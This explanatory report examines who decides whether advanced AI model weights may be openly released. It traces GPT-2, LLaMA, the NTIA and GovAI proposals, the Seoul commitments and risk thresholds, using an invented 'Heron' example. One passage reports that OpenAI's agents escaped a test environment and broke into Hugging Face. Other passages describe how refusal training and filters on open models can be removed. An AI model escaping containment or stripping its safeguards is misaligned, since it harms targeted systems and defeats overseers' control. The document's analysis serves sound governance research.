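# Who decides when advanced AI models may be openly released: developers, safety institutes, standard-setters and enforcers

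## What an open release is and who has a part in the decision

An open release is the publication of an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these "open-weight" models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device.

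The alternative is a closed model, which people can use only through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis ranking in autumn 2026, with open models a few months behind. Most of the strongest open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, come from Chinese companies.

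People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its full source code and a licence that lets anyone change it and pass it on. An open-source AI model would likewise come with its training data and training code as well as its weights, but few developers publish the data and code. Meta's Llama models are the standard example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that Meta supplies the code for running Llama but not for training it, under a licence that restricts use. Users can alter Llama but could not rebuild it from scratch.

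The weights matter most for risk, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that licence terms offer little protection once the weights are public. They cite press reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

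### What a developer gives up by publishing

A month after a model's release, someone might find a way to word requests that gets the model to write working code for breaking into company networks.

If the model is Claude, its developer, Anthropic, may see the trick in use, because it already runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. Anthropic can shut the accounts of the people using the trick, or change the filter or the model for every user at once. If none of that works, it can take the model offline.

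Z.ai has few ways to stop misuse of GLM-5.3, which it released for download in August 2026. It cannot see what people type into copies on their own machines, and it has no accounts there to close. If someone exploits a flaw in the model, Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the person exploiting the flaw has every reason not to. Z.ai can also ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to remove the files. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one against determined people, who can find a copy that someone else stored or uploaded again.

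Keeping these controls does not by itself make a closed model safe. Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, and anyone who stole the weights would have everything an open release gives. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. However, the developer of a closed model can often correct a mistake after release, while the developer of an open model has to find it beforehand.

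According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the 3 December 2026 policy of DeepSeek, a large open-weight developer, treats access through its website or API and publication of the weights as separate decisions, so approval of one does not carry over to the other.

### Benefits and risks

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An open release lets people who could never afford that start from the finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, for uses such as legal drafting or a minority language. They can also keep their data on their own computers by running the model there. A hospital that does this does not have to send patient notes to an outside company's servers.

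Openness also pushes prices down. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so the hosts compete and the price moves toward the cost of computing. The savings can be large, if companies' own figures are right. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut says its coding costs fell 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones.

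Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly and test it for weaknesses, which makes it more likely that someone finds and repairs a flaw. Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open models to defend itself. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that it did so because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Some supporters care most about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent the mass concentration of power.

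The same access creates risks. A developer trains a chat model to refuse certain requests, but a person who holds the weights can train the refusals away. This takes little money or expertise, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, and thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial, since whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter.

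Open models can cause harm without anyone intending it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless material, and standard tests often missed the change. Products built on an open model inherit its flaws, and attackers can study an open model to find weak points in similar closed ones. Developers are working on methods to make models resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues note a gap in the evidence on how well these methods work in practice.

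It is harder to say how much damage open models have done so far. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against taking that as proof of safety. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that both open and closed models run on.

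Hospitals and criminals can download the same openly released model, so a developer cannot offer the benefits without the risks. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may well outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Most of the dispute concerns stronger models, especially the "marginal risk" of a release, which is how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

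### Four tasks and one imaginary model

Governing the open release of a model involves four tasks: measuring what the model could help people do, setting the limit beyond which its weights should stay private, deciding whether to publish them, and enforcing that decision. Public argument tends to treat these tasks as one. To make them easier to keep apart, the example here is an invented model called Heron, with invented test results.

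Heron's developer wants to publish the model's weights. Testers first fine-tune away Heron's refusals and connect it to hacking tools, as a hostile user would. It then breaks into 20 of 50 practice networks. The best open model already available breaks into 14 after the same changes. The result is uncertain, since another week of work might have raised Heron's score to 25. The test also doesn't establish whether six extra networks are too many.

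That depends on a limit, such as a rule that no developer should publish a model that beats existing open models by more than five networks on this test. Writing such a rule takes technical knowledge, because a limit is useless if nobody can measure what it restricts. It also requires judging how much additional crime to accept in exchange for cheaper software and better research. Neither testers nor the company that stands to profit has special authority to make that judgement.

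Heron is over the limit by one, so the developer's managers have to decide what to do. They can keep Heron behind an API, publish a smaller version, or retrain it and test again. If the company set the limit itself, they can also revise the limit and publish anyway. Real developers have about this much freedom. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta cited security and performance as reasons for generally holding back its most advanced technology, and that it released no performance data on Muse Wonder. Outsiders therefore had little information to check Meta's reasoning.

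An enforcer is a body with legal power to demand the test records, fine the developer or restrict the model. Before Heron's managers publish the weights, an enforcer can order them to keep the weights private. If they publish, it can still fine the developer, which may make the next developer more careful, and press the large hosting sites to take the files down. Neither measure stops people from running copies they have already saved.

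Five public bodies do parts of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government and advises on their risks. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US Department of Commerce agency that writes voluntary guidelines on managing AI risk. It houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's official page for CAISI now uses a new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI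 models and, unlike the other four bodies, has legal powers over developers.

### The Centre for Future Generations' proposal

*Beyond the Binary* tries to divide up this work. Özcan and colleagues start from the complaint that one company can release a model with hardly any evaluation when another company would consider it too dangerous to publish. In their example, from 2025, Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is weaker than it looks because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and Özcan and colleagues concede that the two measures are not directly comparable. Their complaint is still valid in that neither company had to pass a common test.

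They sort the people and institutions involved into three groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and enablers | AI developers, funders, investors, open-source communities | Develops models, or supplies the money, infrastructure and platforms behind them |
| Evaluators and standard-setters | Safety institutes, specialists in AI and neighbouring fields, international oversight bodies | Assesses models, defines risks and safety thresholds, develops frameworks |
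| Implementers and enforcers | Governments, security agencies, public institutions | Regulates the use of models, deploys safeguards, turns standards into policy, prepares society for misuse |

The scheme has safety institutes both take the measurements and set the limits. This has a practical advantage, because the institutes know best what a test can detect. But Heron's limit involved a choice about how much harm is acceptable, and a technical institute would be making that choice on the public's behalf unless a government reviewed it. The scheme doesn't assign the decision to release a model to any of its three roles, so by default developers still make it.

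The proposal's best-known idea is tiered release, in which developers make a model more widely available the better the evidence that it is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. A frontier model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. Özcan and colleagues take this restricted access from medicine, where UK Biobank and the American genetics database dbGaP release sensitive records to approved users who accept security rules. For other cases they suggest a sandbox, an environment in which researchers can experiment with a model without holding its weights. They accept that some future models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

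The tiers differ in how much control they preserve. Whoever runs a sandbox keeps the weights and can still shut the sandbox down. Verified access gives researchers the weights, so a single careless or dishonest researcher could turn a restricted release into an open one. The medical databases run a similar risk with patient records, so the comparison is fair in that respect, though Özcan and colleagues later acknowledged that applying it to AI "would require careful new design".

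The proposal gives safety institutes the most to do. Formal international standards, such as those of the standards body ISO, take too long for a field that moves this fast, so the institutes would lead in the meantime by developing risk thresholds and documenting their test methods. The proposal cites UK AISI's work on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) as a model. The institutes would work with specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure, and perhaps with intelligence agencies, whose classified findings they would turn into guidance that others can use. The proposal also suggests that the AI Office's network of outside evaluators develop methods specifically for open-weight models, so that these models are scrutinized as strictly as equally capable closed ones.

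It is doubtful that the institutes can do this together. Özcan and colleagues saw the difficulty in 2025, when the British institute concentrated on frontier risks, Singapore's concentrated on particular applications, and the American one had an uncertain future. The American institute has survived, but its mandate works against common limits. NIST says the institute's duties include working on voluntary agreements and standards, and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

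The proposal also contains no numbers. It refers to models that "exceed defined safety thresholds" without defining any, so Heron's developer could not tell from it whether 20 networks out of 50 is too many. The omission is understandable, because a single figure would have had little basis in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues describe two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which examined different kinds of AI system and conveyed very different degrees of urgency.

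The proposal also gives no body the final word, an omission that is harder to excuse because fixing it does not depend on better science. If a safety institute concludes that Heron should stay closed and its developer disagrees, nothing in the scheme stops the developer from publishing it. An October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute comes closer to an answer. It would protect AI companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release models openly on a regular schedule, each only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. A failed evaluation would block a release, but only for companies that had accepted the bargain.

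## 2019 to 2024: developers decide, and governments begin to watch

### GPT-2 comes out in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses OpenAI's staff feared: fake news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

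GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's staff called the decision to withhold it an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for discussion first. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold GPT-2, but criticised how OpenAI handled the matter and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

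In May OpenAI turned its one-off decision into a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems between them. GPT-2 existed in four sizes, measured in parameters (another word for weights), and OpenAI published them from smallest to largest.

| Month in 2019 | Size published | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Other researchers could probably reproduce the full model |
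| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model about this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | The largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one before, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how, between stages, the staff watched for misuse of the versions already released by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, which they attributed to the press coverage in February, but those people showed little technical understanding, and the staff saw no clear sharing of malicious code. State-backed groups are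 much harder to observe this way, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI also shared the larger versions with four outside research groups. Its contract forbade partners to pass the model on and required them to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

Some of the partners' findings were worrying. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles. A person had chosen the samples, as a real propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but its staff thought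 a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, prompting headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). One reason OpenAI gave was a credibility survey, also by Cornell, in which readers scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version's at 6.07. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk beyond that of the 774-million-parameter version.

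The weakness in this early case of reasoning about marginal risk is that the final step looked small next to a model OpenAI had itself published in August. A developer that compares each release only with its own previous one can reach any level of risk through a series of small steps. A limit set beforehand would prevent that, but OpenAI had none. In August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but not how bad either would have to be.

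OpenAI was also losing its ability to hold GPT-2 back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the model but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked, since motivated people could replicate the results. They recommended that laboratories talk to each other before publishing, because the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others do.

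OpenAI had chosen its own partners, judged their findings and made the final decision. Two years later, in 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested a check on this kind of arrangement, in which a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, would decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access to its next model. The board would not have decided whether to release the model.

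### LLaMA leaks, and Meta opens Llama 2

Sharing a model with selected partners works only while every partner keeps it private. Solaiman and colleagues had pointed out that each extra partner makes a leak more likely. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

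A larger leak followed in 2023. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

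A Meta spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had left Meta in the worst possible position, because the public still had no official access while anyone with bad intentions could find a copy.

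On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, includes the senators' complaint that wide distribution had been a realistic prospect even without Meta's authorisation. The letter could embarrass Meta but could not recall the copies already in circulation. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter and told his staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

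Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 openly. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and most businesses could use them for free. The licence banned a list of harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, but it also released the untuned base models, and anyone could fine-tune either.

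The two releases gave users similar powers. Meta meant to control who held LLaMA but lost that control through a leak, whereas it deliberately gave up control of Llama 2, keeping only the right to enforce a licence against people it might never identify. No law required Meta to get anyone's approval for either release. The leak also weakened a common argument for restricting access to later models, since a developer that gives weights to hundreds of approved researchers has to plan for the possibility that everyone will get them.

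### The GovAI argument that some models should stay closed

Later in 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Elizabeth Seger then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. The paper did not claim that any existing model was too risky. It focused on models that match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks, and on "extreme" harms, such as significant physical harm or disruption to the basic functions of society.

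Their argument depends on whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. They accept that it has mostly helped defenders with ordinary software, because many people can inspect the code, find bugs and patch them. But they expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models become more capable. A flaw in a model can take a long time to study and may have no simple fix, and an attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards and train in new abilities.

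This part of the argument is a forecast based on how models work, and Seger and colleagues had no measurements of attacks and defences to test it against. Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, for example, open models helped Hugging Face defend itself.

Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can get many of the benefits of openness by other means. A company could let safety researchers study a closed model through a special research API, or give the weights to approved collaborators and record who they are. Seger and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks, citing researchers who wanted to know what one kind of training had done to an OpenAI model but could not tell whether the two versions they were comparing differed in other ways. A company that receives more requests than it can handle may also favour researchers who suit its commercial interests.

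Supporters of open models would object that all this leaves power with a few companies. Seger and colleagues take the objection seriously but think openness spreads power less than people expect. It helps outsiders build products and adapt models to local needs, but does little to help them train a leading model of their own, which few can afford. A company that releases a model can also absorb the improvements outsiders make and hire people who already know its tools. Above all, an open release gives the wider public little say over how companies and governments run AI. Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public a say more directly, through measures such as citizens' assemblies or company oversight boards chosen with the help of a public lottery.

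Their recommendations give different parts of the release decision to different bodies:

- Developers would assess the risks before each release. Outside testers would get to fine-tune the model first and see whether its safeguards survive. After users easily disabled Stable Diffusion's safety filter, Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions.
- Standard-setters would work with open-source communities on detailed rules for when to publish each component of a model. NIST and ISO had issued AI standards by 2023 but did not seem to have dealt with open releases of this kind. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, could contribute, though its members generally kept their best models closed.
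- Governments would oversee releases and enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, through liability law, licences or fines. Seger and colleagues doubted that voluntary standards would suffice, partly because a company could choose friendly assessors.

The scheme is clearer about duties than about who makes the final decision. Seger and colleagues say a developer should keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits, but they set no level of risk at which a government should overrule a developer that disagrees. They mention compulsory authorisation for large releases as one possibility, which would give the government the final decision. Their proposal is also compatible with liability, which would leave the decision with the developer and make it pay for a bad one.

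### Two safety institutes without powers

Seger and colleagues had suggested that a body such as the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce could decide which researchers got access to advanced models. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was to test advanced models, do safety research and share what it learned with policymakers and other countries.

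The new institute was part of the government's science and technology department, with no statute of its own. It could not require a developer to hand over a model or keep one closed. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator, and the institute took no responsibility for the release decisions of companies whose models it tested.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it inside NIST, which has no regulatory powers over AI developers. The institute's job was to evaluate advanced models and to develop tests and guidance. Like its British counterpart, it depended on companies' cooperation, since Congress had passed no law giving it access to their models.

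On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each give it access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with the British institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but neither company had given them a veto.

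No leading developer of open models signed these agreements. Anthropic kept the weights of all its Claude models private, and OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2. Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1, then its largest model, only five weeks earlier. At a summit in Seoul that May, Meta had promised, along with other companies, to set risk thresholds for its models, but that promise did not give the American institute the right to test them.

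The omission matters because testing can change who gets an open model's weights only if it finishes before they are published. The first agreements left out the companies that could not correct a mistake after release, while covering those that could do so most easily.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

The White House had meanwhile asked another agency what to do about open weights. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order required companies training the largest models to report information to the government, including safety test results, but it did not require a licence to release a model.

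Section 4.6 of the order dealt with "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks, the benefits and the right policy for models with widely available weights, and then report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, took on the work.

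NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which gave the public until 27 March to comment. The agency received 332 comments and held two public events. It published its response, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), at the end of July. In it, officials weighed three policies, judging open models by their marginal risk.

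The government could restrict model weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and rival states. But it would also slow safety research and could push talent and investment abroad, and developers in other countries could still release similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A rule based on size would also miss small models that cause harm. NTIA noted that people were already making sexual images of children with models far below the order's size limit.

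At the other extreme, the government could leave open models alone or promote them with subsidies and favourable purchasing rules. That would put the lightest burden on developers and help small firms and universities, but it would leave officials poorly informed if a dangerous model appeared.

NTIA chose to monitor the risks of open weights and build up the ability to respond. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. In a fact sheet published with the report, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to systems then available. Officials also argued that a ban would cut off some of the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified.

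The monitoring would repeat a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. Most of the recommendations are addressed to "the federal government" as a whole, so it is only partly clear who would do what.

| Step | What it involves | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Test leading models, set standards for audits, fund research, and draw up a list of risks with warning signs and a threshold for each | The US AI Safety Institute would test leading models. Several agencies would do research, and subject experts would maintain the risk cases |
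| Evaluate evidence | Compare the warning signs with the thresholds, and track how far open models lag behind closed ones | The federal government, with no lead agency |
| Act | Restrict weights or model access, or reduce the risk in another way | The agency responsible for the risk, using existing powers or new ones from Congress |

An appendix uses a grid to show how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with legally unrestricted supplies, the appendix suggests that the government consider restricting either certain models or the supplies. If sellers of the materials were already heavily regulated, the same person's ability would call for no action. If an average adult could succeed despite that regulation,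 the suggested response is to restrict models. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

This is closer to a decision procedure than the GovAI proposal is. It links a test result to a choice between specific measures, and it allows for the possibility that a rule about laboratory supplies may sometimes do more good than a rule about weights. But the responsible agency would still have to use its judgement to choose between the measures, and NTIA did not examine in detail whether existing law would let an agency restrict weights. Congress passed no law to settle the matter, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on large models, that September.

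Waiting for evidence is also risky when a release cannot be undone. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious danger might come only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. It proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, and called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". If tests showed that a closed model could help an amateur build a weapon, the government would have that long to decide whether to restrict open models with the same ability.

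On this view, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had some value for open models, because tests of the companies' closed models could provide the early warning. The warning would be useful only if it left officials enough time to act, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. Capabilities were also moving into smaller models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although it was too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use model.

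President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA had already delivered its report, and its recommendations were not binding, so the revocation lifted no restriction on open weights. But the administration that had commissioned the report left office less than six months after its publication, before any agency had announced a threshold for restricting open weights. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the new administration asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and told agencies to encourage open models. The plan set no level of risk at which the government would consider keeping a model's weights private.

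## From May 2024: how risk thresholds for release are written

### The promise in Seoul

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to set risk thresholds. Several signatories published model weights, including Meta, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed too.

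The terms appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the summit's opening day. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models. The framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk, unless reduced, became "intolerable", and explain how the company would stay below it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

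The companies were to write the thresholds themselves and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", so a government could comment on a threshold but could not reject it. Each company would also test its own model and decide whether it had crossed the threshold, and nobody had the job of enforcing the result.

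The press release treats all kinds of deployment alike, but the promise is harder to keep for an open release. A company that runs a model behind an API can count its filters and account bans among the safeguards that keep risk below the threshold. Those safeguards don't work once the weights are published, because users can remove the filters and run the model without an account. Read literally, the promise should therefore stop an open release at a lower level of capability than a closed one. However, each company could decide whether to read it that way.

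At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for dangers such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The Paris summit ended without any such thresholds, so developers still had only the ones they had set themselves.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The British government had added more signatories by February 2025, but the original 16 did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, which released some of the strongest open-weight models of that year.

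*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes most frameworks as sets of if-then rules. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company might offer it only to verified users. If it crosses a higher one, the company might withhold it from the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Zhang cautions that the frameworks are largely untested and might not hold under pressure.

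### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for limits on quite different things.

| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation used in training | Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, or help someone do | Heron may not beat existing open models by more than five practice networks |
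| Outcome threshold | The harm that results | SB 1047, the Californian bill, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage |
| Risk threshold | The probability of a harm, combined with its severity | Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours |

A compute threshold is the easiest type to apply, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, but it is also the least directly related to what people care about. NIST warned in the January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that training compute has an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and to the risk of misuse. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, participants in a public consultation generally wanted several types of threshold, each with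 its own purpose, and wanted more than one party to set them. They disagreed about the role of compute.

Company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, since testers can check a capability before release. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes it in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), a post discussed below.

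The wording leaves testers to decide how much help is significant. Several companies faced this problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. Releasing a model with extra safeguards works much better for a closed model than for an open one.

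A capability is also only part of a risk. A person with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and a way to spread it. An outcome threshold is defined by the harm itself, but nobody can observe the harm until it happens, and by then an open model's weights are on thousands of computers. To apply the threshold before release, a developer has to predict whether the model will lead to that harm.

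A risk threshold makes that prediction explicit. It is the best guide to what a society will accept, but the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against millions of flights, but there is no comparable record of pandemics started with the help of AI. A sensible compromise is to choose an acceptable level of risk, estimate which capability would produce it, and then test for that capability. The estimate will be rough, but outsiders can challenge it if it is written down.

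In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tried to supply some of the missing limits by proposing thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. They advised developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since waiting for complete data could mean setting a limit only after a model had crossed it. That advice suits open releases particularly well, because developers cannot take back released weights if they set a limit too late. The thresholds were recommendations that developers were free to ignore.

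### The same capability behind an API and in the open

A model can pass a risk threshold as a closed service and fail it as an open release. As an invented example, suppose Heron's developer will accept no more than 10 additional serious break-ins a year and expects 1,000 people a year to try to use Heron for hacking. With Heron's full help, 5% of them would succeed at a break-in they could not otherwise have managed, which makes 50 additional break-ins a year.

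If Heron stays behind an API, the developer's filters stop 900 of the 1,000 people. Account bans stop half of the remaining 100. Of the 50 who still get Heron's help, 5% succeed, so the developer expects 2.5 additional break-ins a year, well within its limit.

If the developer publishes the weights, the filters and bans no longer apply. Some people will still give up because they lack the hardware or cannot find a copy with the refusals removed. Even if half give up, the other 500 get Heron's full help and 25 of them succeed. The open release therefore breaks the limit, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

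Mistakes also do less harm with the closed service. Suppose someone publishes a trick that gets half of all hackers past Heron's filters. Break-ins would then run at 12.5 a year, over the limit, but if the developer fixed the filters after a month, the total for the year would be only about 3.3. Suppose instead that the testers were wrong and 10% of people succeed with Heron's help, not 5%. The closed service would then cause 5 extra break-ins a year and the open release 50, which its developer could do little to reduce.

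This calculation leaves out the benefit to defenders, which is unfair to open models. If free access to Heron's weights helped companies prevent 20 break-ins a year that API access would not have prevented, the open release would add only 5 break-ins a year overall and would pass. People who disagree about open models often disagree about how many break-ins open weights would prevent, and nobody has measured this well.

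A developer can test how a model's risks differ between open and closed access. NIST recommends that testers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights, and find the lowest level that would allow harm. If testers can make Heron dangerous only when they have the weights, the result supports keeping it behind an API. If they can do so through the API, the closed service is also a risk.

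### NIST's two drafts

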